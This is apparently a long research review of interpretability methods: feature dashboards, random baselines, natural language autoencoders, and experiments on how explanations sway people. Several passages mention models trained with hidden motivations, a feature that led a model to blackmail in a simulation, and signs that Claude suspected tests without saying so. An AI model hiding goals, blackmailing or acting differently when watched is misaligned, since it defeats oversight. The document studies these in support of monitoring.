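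"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traced the illusion both to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space and to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people might write. The illusion also occurred with directions across many units, so switching from units to features doesn't remove it. The paper recommended testing a label on several datasets.

### Do weak activations matter?

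*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already offered a counterargument, that strong activations matter more because they change the output more.

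A later measurement supports the reply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in a language model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most weak activations therefore seem to matter little, at least on the text Goodfire used. But this doesn't make the top 20 examples a fair sample. If the same share applied to the bridge feature, the strongest 8% would be 800 words, 300 of them not about bridges.

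In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether people can make sense of features at every level of activation. They sorted each feature's activations into ten levels. The person taking the test saw five excerpts, four from one level and one that did not activate the feature, and had to pick out the one that did not. Nobody wrote labels for the features, so bad wording could not lower the score.

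The researchers took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time at the strongest activation level, compared with 20% for guessing. Someone who knew the answer in 55% of the trials and guessed in the rest would also score 64%. The researchers scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. On the most interpretable features, they scored above 75% even at weak activation levels, which is evidence that these features' weak activations are not just noise.

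However, the four excerpts that activated the feature always came from the same activation level. A feature could respond to bridges when strongly active and to tourist attractions when weakly active, and still score well at both levels. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran a second test in which all five excerpts activated the feature, but one came from a different level. A language model could pick out a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time, so weak and strong examples often differ visibly. It could not pick out a strong example among weak ones. The first test may also be easier than it seems, because the odd excerpt came from unrelated text and the model could identify it by topic alone.

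### Features that stay silent

Unlike these tests, the method in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows what a feature misses. A language model writes new texts like those that activated a feature, to see which ones the feature misses. The researchers applied the method to a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million features. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini saw 15 excerpts and wrote ten new ones. It did not see a label, so a bad label could not make a feature look unreliable.

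Of the features tested, 1,347 had labels that predicted activations well, with a score of at least 0.9. Most of these features were reasonably sensitive, but 82 of them, about 6%, responded to no more than half of the new texts that should have activated them, and their dashboards did not show this. Twenty-three of those responded to no more than a fifth.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared texts that had failed to activate a feature with excerpts that had activated it, without knowing which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real excerpts indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, so the failures were usually due to the feature rather than the texts.

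The 6% may be too low for the whole autoencoder. The researchers excluded features that were rare or that stopped responding when an excerpt was shortened, which removed 79% of their original sample of 10,000.

One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, where a feature for mathematics, for example, may stay off in a text about algebra because a feature for algebra is active instead. The sparsity term encourages this. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger. A larger autoencoder can have more specific features with tidier dashboards, but each feature may detect what it is named after less reliably.

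### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues had tested heatmaps on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared these versions of each:

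- The ordinary trained model.
- A model in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same average and spread as the originals.
- A similar model that kept only the trained weights for converting tokens to numbers and back.
- The model as it was before any training.
- A control in which the trained model received new random numbers for a token every time the token occurred, so that "file" never looked the same twice.

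The researchers trained autoencoders on all of the networks and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labeled the features, and the researchers scored the labels with a version of EleutherAI's method, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The control shows that the procedure does not give high scores to just any label. Labels score well when they describe something real in the network, but even a random network contains information about which token it has just received. An autoencoder can easily find a direction for "file" in such a network, and the label "the word file" is then accurate, but it does not describe anything the network learned in training.

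Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label scores had missed. They measured how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, measured over the examples that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "file" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = 3. H rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random ones. H is only a rough measure of abstractness, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated tokens would also have H = 3.

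In small models, however, random networks scored noticeably worse than trained ones, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer model. Researchers who studied models trained on chess games also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

The experiment is strong evidence that a high average label score cannot show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. It does not show that the features of trained models are illusions. It also provides no evidence about steering with features or removing them, because a network with random weights doesn't write sensible text for a feature to influence. Heap and colleagues recommend keeping the scores but reporting those of random networks beside them.

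### Training the autoencoder twice

An autoencoder starts with random weights too. If its features were already in the language model, a second autoencoder with different starting weights should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them when they started from different random weights. Other autoencoder designs found more consistent features.

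In 2009, Erhan and colleagues found that different random starts mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit, which suggested that the pattern was a property of the unit. By that standard, most of the Llama features are partly products of the autoencoder. They may still be useful, since there can be several good ways to divide up the same activations, but one dashboard is not enough to conclude that "the model has a feature for this."

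### Two features for green

A dashboard's promoted words are supposed to indicate what a feature does to the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results published in May, describes two features whose promoted words did not reveal that their effects differed. Both features responded to the word "green" in similar excerpts, promoted words for green, and were active when the model was asked for the color of grass. When the researchers suppressed one, the model answered "red", but suppressing the other did not change the answer.

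The second feature affected later features that deal with the numerical codes programmers use for colors, so the researchers asked the model for the code for green and suppressed the feature again. The model answered with the code for blue instead. This is a good test because the prediction came from the network's connections and could easily have failed.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. The score is 0 if that feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last.

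| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.5 |
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Given the top-activating examples, the model did barely better than a random order would. The researchers had picked features that were hard to tell apart, so a typical dashboard is probably more informative than this result suggests. But auditors often face groups of similar features. In one audit, several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one of them made a model resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario when researchers turned it up.

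### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect feature can still be useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, the natural alternative, detected prompts from users with harmful intentions. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labeled examples of what it should detect. Ordinary probes detected such prompts almost perfectly, even kinds they had not been fitted to. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did worse on the unfamiliar kinds, and no single feature was good enough. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

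This was a fair comparison for that purpose. Each feature has gaps, and the autoencoder discards part of the activations, while a probe can use all of them. But to train a probe, researchers have to know in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. Features don't require either step, so they are more likely to be useful when researchers don't yet know what is wrong with a model.

Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked auditors to find it. In early rounds, interpretability tools helped the auditors trace the model's odd behavior to the training data that caused it. Features have also helped explain individual answers. In 2025, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the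 model answered "Sacramento". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) treat this as the best available kind of evidence because the test could have contradicted the explanation, though they note that the features came from a second network trained to imitate Claude.

### Back to single units

If autoencoders add their own choices to the result, researchers could try working without them. Nick Cammarata, who sorted hundreds of images of curves by hand in 2020, now argues that researchers gave up on single units too early. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, 2026), he withdraws one of the best-known examples from *Zoom In*, the car detector whose information spreads over several dog units. He writes that no later unit uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another such circuit.

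He also retrained the image classifier with later improvements to its architecture. The share of units in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main function in each direction (positive or negative), whereas Bricken and colleagues' rater could form no hypothesis about a typical unit in their 2023 study.

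The results for the classifier seriously challenge the view that networks have to mix unrelated things. The 90% figure is harder to evaluate. Cammarata calls it preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, one unit responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. He counts these as offshoots of one idea, but a stricter judge might not.

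In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single units on practical tasks. The units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with single units worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

In reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate problems in situations unlike those a model was trained on. A unit that has one clear meaning on ordinary text may not keep that meaning in such situations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had much the same concern about BERT. Someone could test this by labeling units on ordinary text and scoring the labels on deliberately strange prompts.

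### Old faults and new checks

Dashboards have several of the faults that researchers had already found in pictures of image classifiers.

| Fault in the earlier pictures | In dashboards | How researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|
| They show only the strongest activations | Recurs if one looks only at the top examples | Excerpts from every level, and the odd-one-out test |
| Even random directions give coherent rows of photographs | Recurs: features of random networks get good label scores | Random networks as a baseline |
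| They don't show what a unit misses | Recurs | New texts that resemble the examples |
| They don't show whether the network uses the unit | Recurs in part, since promoted words are a rough guide | Suppressing a feature and predicting the result |
| Constraints shape the image | Recurs in another form: the autoencoder's size, penalty and random start affect which features it finds | Training it again |
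| Synthesized images are unlike real inputs | Absent from the excerpts, but strong steering has a similar problem | Removing a feature at its ordinary activation |

Several of these checks were adapted from earlier work, including the random baseline, which came from research on heatmaps, and the odd-one-out test, which came from a task in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. The main change is that researchers can now measure selectivity and sensitivity for thousands of features at once, because a language model can write the labels and the test material. This introduces a new source of error, since the same kind of system both produces the explanation and grades it.

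### What the laboratories did

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on them directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, describes cases that influenced the team, including one in which simple steering worked better than complicated methods.

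Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable components. This proved difficult, and the team now favors work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Translating activations into text proved more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

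The simplest of these tools produce single words. The Jacobian lens averages over many positions in many texts to estimate which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to use later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations that give poor readouts and filters out spurious words. They report that it is better at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The filters make the output cleaner, as regularizers did for earlier images, so it matters that the researchers tested more than how clean the output looked.

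Other tools write whole sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the best known of them to the public. It starts with copies of the language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. If h is the original list of activations and ĥ the reconstructed one, the verbalizer earns the reward

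−‖h − ĥ‖²

Training the two together makes the descriptions better at conveying h, but doesn't require them to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge this, but found that the descriptions became more informative during training. The text reads as fluent English because the verbalizer first learns from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty then keeps it close to that style. Like the image generator of 2016, which could draw only plausible objects, the verbalizer has a learned prior, so it tends to write only plausible sentences, whatever the activations contain.

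### How a false sentence can earn a high reward

Suppose a model has only two kinds of activation, one for texts about fraud and one for recipes. The verbalizer writes "a man named Ellis" for fraud and "a ship in a harbor" for recipes. The reconstructor learns which sentence goes with which activation and recovers both activations exactly. The reward is at its maximum even though both sentences are false. Šekrst and Geld make the general argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining it.

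Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split the autoencoders' descriptions of the models' activations into separate claims and compared these with the text each model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell.

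That description gets the name wrong but is right that the text is about someone's real name. Such information is useful. Another language model that saw only the descriptions answered questions about the topic, sentiment and grammar of the original texts with 79% to 86% accuracy. A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true, because the method is meant to reveal thoughts that the text doesn't contain. But readers who see an invented name have good reason to doubt a thought in the next sentence that they can't check.

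When the researchers repeated the procedure on three models, reconstruction improved with more training, but the descriptions got worse in these respects. They also cite a study in which autoencoders started from differently written descriptions. The autoencoders reconstructed activations about equally well, but some of their texts were much less plausible than others.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded descriptions for true claims about the text and penalized them for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, but doing it only briefly at the end improved accuracy substantially. However, the reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text. A description could become reliable about names while its account of the model's reasoning stayed as unreliable as before, and readers might then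 believe both.

### What would show that the text is faithful

The most widely reported claims concern whether a model knows it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the verbalizer's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% for real conversations, so the verbalizer was not inventing suspicion everywhere. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* reports a rate below 5% in a smaller model on other tests. The difference may be due to the model, the tests or the method.

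The announcement was subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". According to Šekrst and Geld, the Japanese site GIGAZINE and the Chinese outlet 36Kr then reported that the method put the thoughts of AI models into words or revealed their actual thoughts. Anthropic did warn that the descriptions can be wrong, and said its researchers read them for recurring themes and try to confirm the findings by other means.

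One way to test a description of a model's activations is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes. When Claude was about to complete a couplet, the description mentioned ending on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activations contained a plan for the rhyme, because the edit could have failed to produce this specific effect.

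Another way to test a method is to plant something for it to find. In the audit of a model with a hidden motivation, auditors who had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the autoencoders, even when they had other interpretability tools. Because the researchers knew the right answer, a plausible but invented answer would not have counted as a success.

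A third test is whether the descriptions add anything to what one could infer without the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier methods and found that one could do well on the usual benchmarks without access to the activations. It also found that the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the described model's. The results for newer methods are mixed. Bazzani and Mossing had a small model estimate when a book was written, how old a blogger was and what a student's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But they also cite a finding that natural language autoencoders gave no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how editing the prompt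 would change a model's behavior.

The available evidence doesn't establish whether the measure of suspicion of being tested tracks what the model believes. Steering the model and making prompts more realistic changed the measure in the expected direction, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it would also have changed if the activations merely represented how artificial the prompt looked. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model to treat a certain kind of artificial-looking prompt as real, and confirming from its behavior that it does. If the descriptions still mentioned suspicion, they would reflect how the prompt looked rather than what the model believed about it.

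## Whether images change what people believe: the experimental evidence

If a newspaper reader saw the picture of Google's cat and concluded that the network knew what a cat was, the idea may have come from the picture, the headline or the article. To find out whether a picture changed someone's beliefs, researchers need to know what similar people would have believed without seeing it.

Researchers can make that comparison with an experiment in which all participants read the same text, a randomly chosen group also sees the picture, and everyone then answers the same questions. No published study appears to have done this for DeepDream, activation atlases or feature dashboards, with either the public or experts, so the existing evidence is less direct.

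| Kind of evidence | What exists for pictures of networks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Tests of how well pictures help people predict a unit's activation | They didn't ask what people believed about networks |
| Interviews | Recollections of people whom DeepDream drew into the field | People who lost interest are missing |
| Surveys | Apparently none about these pictures | One survey can't separate a picture's effect from that of everything else people have read |
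| Citations | Papers that list pictures as evidence for a claim | Researchers may cite pictures for what they already believed |
| Teaching | Slides and reading lists | They show what teachers presented, not what students concluded |

The clearest record of experts changing their minds is in their papers. Between 2014 and 2016, for example, Nguyen and colleagues reversed their view of whether networks learn the global structure of objects. Their new pictures probably contributed to the change, but the retraining experiments they ran to check those pictures may have contributed too.

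### Brain scans beside news articles

Psychologists have tested whether images change what people believe, but with brain scans rather than pictures of neural networks. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is Believing*, asked students to read short articles about brain research and rate them on a four-point scale. In the first experiment, the studies were fictitious and the reasoning was bad. One article reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves math skills. Each student read three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated whether the scientific reasoning made sense.

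| Experiment | Students | What the brain image competed with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | A bar graph or no picture | 0.26 |
| 2 | 128 | A colorful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain | 0.20 |
| 3 | 108 | No picture | 0.40 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The second result is weak because it is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", which had no errors in its reasoning. Students who saw the article with a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The image did not affect whether they thought the headline summarized the article well.

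McCabe and Castel suggested that brain images persuade people by giving an abstract mental process a physical basis. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* says the idea that such images have undue influence began to spread with their paper. Other writers soon exaggerated the result. One article in an education journal claimed that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe statements, although the experiments had tested only undergraduates.

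Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (Non)persuasive Power of a Brain Image*, wanted to build on the effect but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten more times with a total of 1,971 people, including students, members of the public and online workers. In half of these experiments, the article included criticism from experts.

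Combined with the original data, the results give an estimated effect of 0.07 points on the four-point scale for the brain image, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The difference in the original experiment was 0.26 points. In four of the ten replications, people who saw the image agreed slightly less than those who didn't. The image may have a very small effect, but the original experiment, with about 54 people in each group, was far too small to measure it.

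The replications didn't repeat the first experiment, so they don't directly test whether a brain image makes bad reasoning look better. But Michael and colleagues also cite studies of mock jurors in which brain images had little or no influence of their own on verdicts.

Neuroscience language affected people's judgments more than pictures did. An earlier study had found that people are more satisfied with a bad explanation if it contains neuroscience language. Michael and colleagues repeated the study five times, with 797 people, and again found the effect. Across the new and original data, the language raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale.

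### What this means for pictures of networks

The brain-image result seemed obvious, and scholars in several fields repeated it before anyone had replicated it. The belief that pictures of networks mislead people is about as plausible but has less evidence. For example, Spratt may be right that talk of hallucinations distracted the public from DeepDream's purpose, but nobody tested what readers thought.

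If pictures of networks affect people as brain images did in the replications, the captions and labels may have persuaded readers more than the pictures did. The cat's picture, for example, appeared above a caption about a network that "taught itself", and one of Claude's features had the label "Treacherous turns".

Synthesized images might affect readers differently from brain images, for two reasons. The brain images repeated information that was already in the text, while a synthesized image is often the main evidence a reader gets for what a unit detects. Michael and colleagues also speculate that a scan of the frontal lobes is no more helpful to most people than an ink blot, because they can't connect it to anything they know, whereas anyone can recognize a cat's face. These differences are reasons to run the experiment, but we can't predict its result from them.

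### Data scientists and their charts

Experts might be harder to mislead. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The model in the study used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, which produced a spike in the chart for age. Only four of the 11 data scientists they observed noticed anything wrong with that chart. On average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

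In a survey of another 197 people, about half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. Compared with people who saw the correct charts, they were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored the charts. But they were equally confident in the explanations and rated the model as equally ready for use. Depending on the chart, 2% to 6% of participants could accurately say what its score axis meant.

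Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust such tools, partly because the tools produce visualizations. The over-trust is well supported, but the evidence that visualizations contribute to it comes mainly from what participants said, since every participant saw charts and there was no comparison group without them. The charts also described tables of data, and people may read a picture of a dog's face quite differently. More experienced participants were more skeptical, which is some reason to expect that interpretability researchers would over-trust the tools less.

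### Explanations with nothing in them

Another way to test whether an explanation persuades by its content is to remove that content. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies".

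Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in an app that recommends meals. Some users read real explanations, and others read sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Both groups reported more trust than users who got no explanation. The app also recommended a salad to a person who disliked salad. Four of the ten users with empty explanations accepted the recommendation, as did four of the ten with real ones. None of the ten users without an explanation accepted it. The study had only 30 participants, all from IT backgrounds, so the result is suggestive at most.

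In a larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to claim Social Security benefits and were then tested without help. Those who had read real explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, and those who had read empty ones by 3.1 years. The two groups were equally satisfied with the program that gave the explanations. But empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice than no explanations did, so the researchers didn't find the photocopier effect where they had expected it.

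In the experiment closest to pictures of image classifiers, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with a simulated classifier's answers. Some students also saw red boxes around the parts of the photograph that had supposedly decided the answer. The boxes marked either features such as eyes and ears, or background and nondescript patches of fur. The students then guessed how often the classifier would be right on new photographs.

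Students did not rate the classifier as more accurate when they saw sensible boxes than when they saw none. Senseless boxes made them underestimate its accuracy, even though they had seen how often it was right. This counts against the idea that any picture increases trust. Real classifiers often rely on texture, so a box around a patch of fur may be the correct explanation even if it looks senseless, and people may trust a network less because of an accurate picture.

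Other studies disagree about whether explanations raise trust at all:

- In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust rose with explanations in the form of rules, visuals and language alike, so pictures had no special advantage.
- In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust people reported, and lowered it for the most accurate classifier.
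- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to pick out winning Eurovision songs. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a bogus explanation.
- *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports that misleading explanations got domain experts to trust a model they would otherwise have found untrustworthy. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

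The last result is the most relevant to how researchers choose pictures. The explanations worked by leaving out what would have worried the experts. In a similar way, a row of top-activating examples can leave out a unit's other meanings.

### Feeling that one understands

People can also be wrong about how much they have learned. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, in which people without technical training read explanations of individual predictions. According to Shymanski and colleagues, the participants rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it than before.

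The feeling of understanding does have some relation to actual understanding, though. Among the data scientists Kaur and colleagues surveyed, confidence in understanding the charts correlated with accuracy in reading them (0.49). In the Social Security experiment, people who said the explanations had helped them tended to make smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32), but how much they liked the program was unrelated to their errors.

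Recent studies of language models found similar results. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared two answers to the same question and did not always trust the better one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) accounts for what people already know. People who couldn't solve a problem themselves did much better when they saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, than when they saw only its answer. A study of network pictures should therefore record how much each person knows beforehand.

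### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan contains many spots, and about 50 of every 1,000 that have nothing to do with the photographs will pass a 5% threshold by chance. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

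*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and cites the randomized networks of Adebayo and of Heap and their colleagues as examples. It proposes a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and count the number k of random copies that score at least as well. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

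With 100 random copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and 0.21 if 20 do. The paper applies this test to linear probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. In the same test, probes for the location of places did beat the random baseline in the last layers of a small Pythia model.

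The comparison with the salmon is useful for judging whether a finding is real, but it has no bearing on whether anyone believes the finding. The paper itself says that its framework is not meant for studies of what people understand. People may reject a false picture or form a false belief from an accurate one. Showing that dashboards have misled people therefore requires evidence of what people came to believe, as well as evidence that a dashboard looks convincing for a random network.

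### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could start with real units and features for which they have already measured selectivity, sensitivity and effect on the output. They would write a short news article about each one and randomly assign readers to see it with one of the following:

- no picture
- a synthesized image
- nine top-activating photographs
- an attractive image from an unrelated unit, to measure the effect of having any picture at all
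- a small table of the measured frequencies

Half of the readers in each group would read that the unit "detects dogs", and the other half would read that it "responds strongly to some photographs of dogs". This would separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the wording.

The questions should have correct answers. For the invented dog unit, they would be:

| Question | Correct answer |
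|---|---|
| Of 100 photographs that turn the unit on, how many show a dog? | 14 |
| Of 100 photographs of dogs, how many turn the unit on? | 30 |
| Of 100 dogs that the network gets right, how many would it still get right without the unit? | 100 |

Suppose readers without a picture answer 40 to the first question on average, and readers with the synthesized image answer 70. The picture has raised the average answer by 30 points and made it less accurate. For a unit whose correct answer is 90, the same change would make it more accurate. The study therefore needs some units that their pictures represent well and some that they don't, or it will show only that pictures persuade people.

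The study would also need about 100 readers for each kind of picture to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in McCabe and Castel's third experiment, and roughly 1,200 for an effect as small as the pooled estimate from the replications. Asking the same questions again a month later would show whether any change lasted.

The questions would have to vary with the type of picture. A study could ask people who have seen DeepDream images to predict what the program would add if the network had learned only from photographs of buildings. It could show researchers who use dashboards either the top excerpts alone or excerpts from every level of activation, then ask them to estimate how much of the feature's activity fits its label. Experts are scarce, so the dashboard part could detect only large effects.

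An experiment today can't recover what people thought in 2012 or 2015, since many readers have now seen such pictures and used AI themselves. But researchers left a written record of their views. One could take a random sample of the papers that cite *Feature Visualization* and note which claim each cites it for and whether it cites any other evidence. This would show how often a picture was the only support for a claim. Comparing the claims with what the same researchers wrote before 2017 would show whether the claims were new to them.
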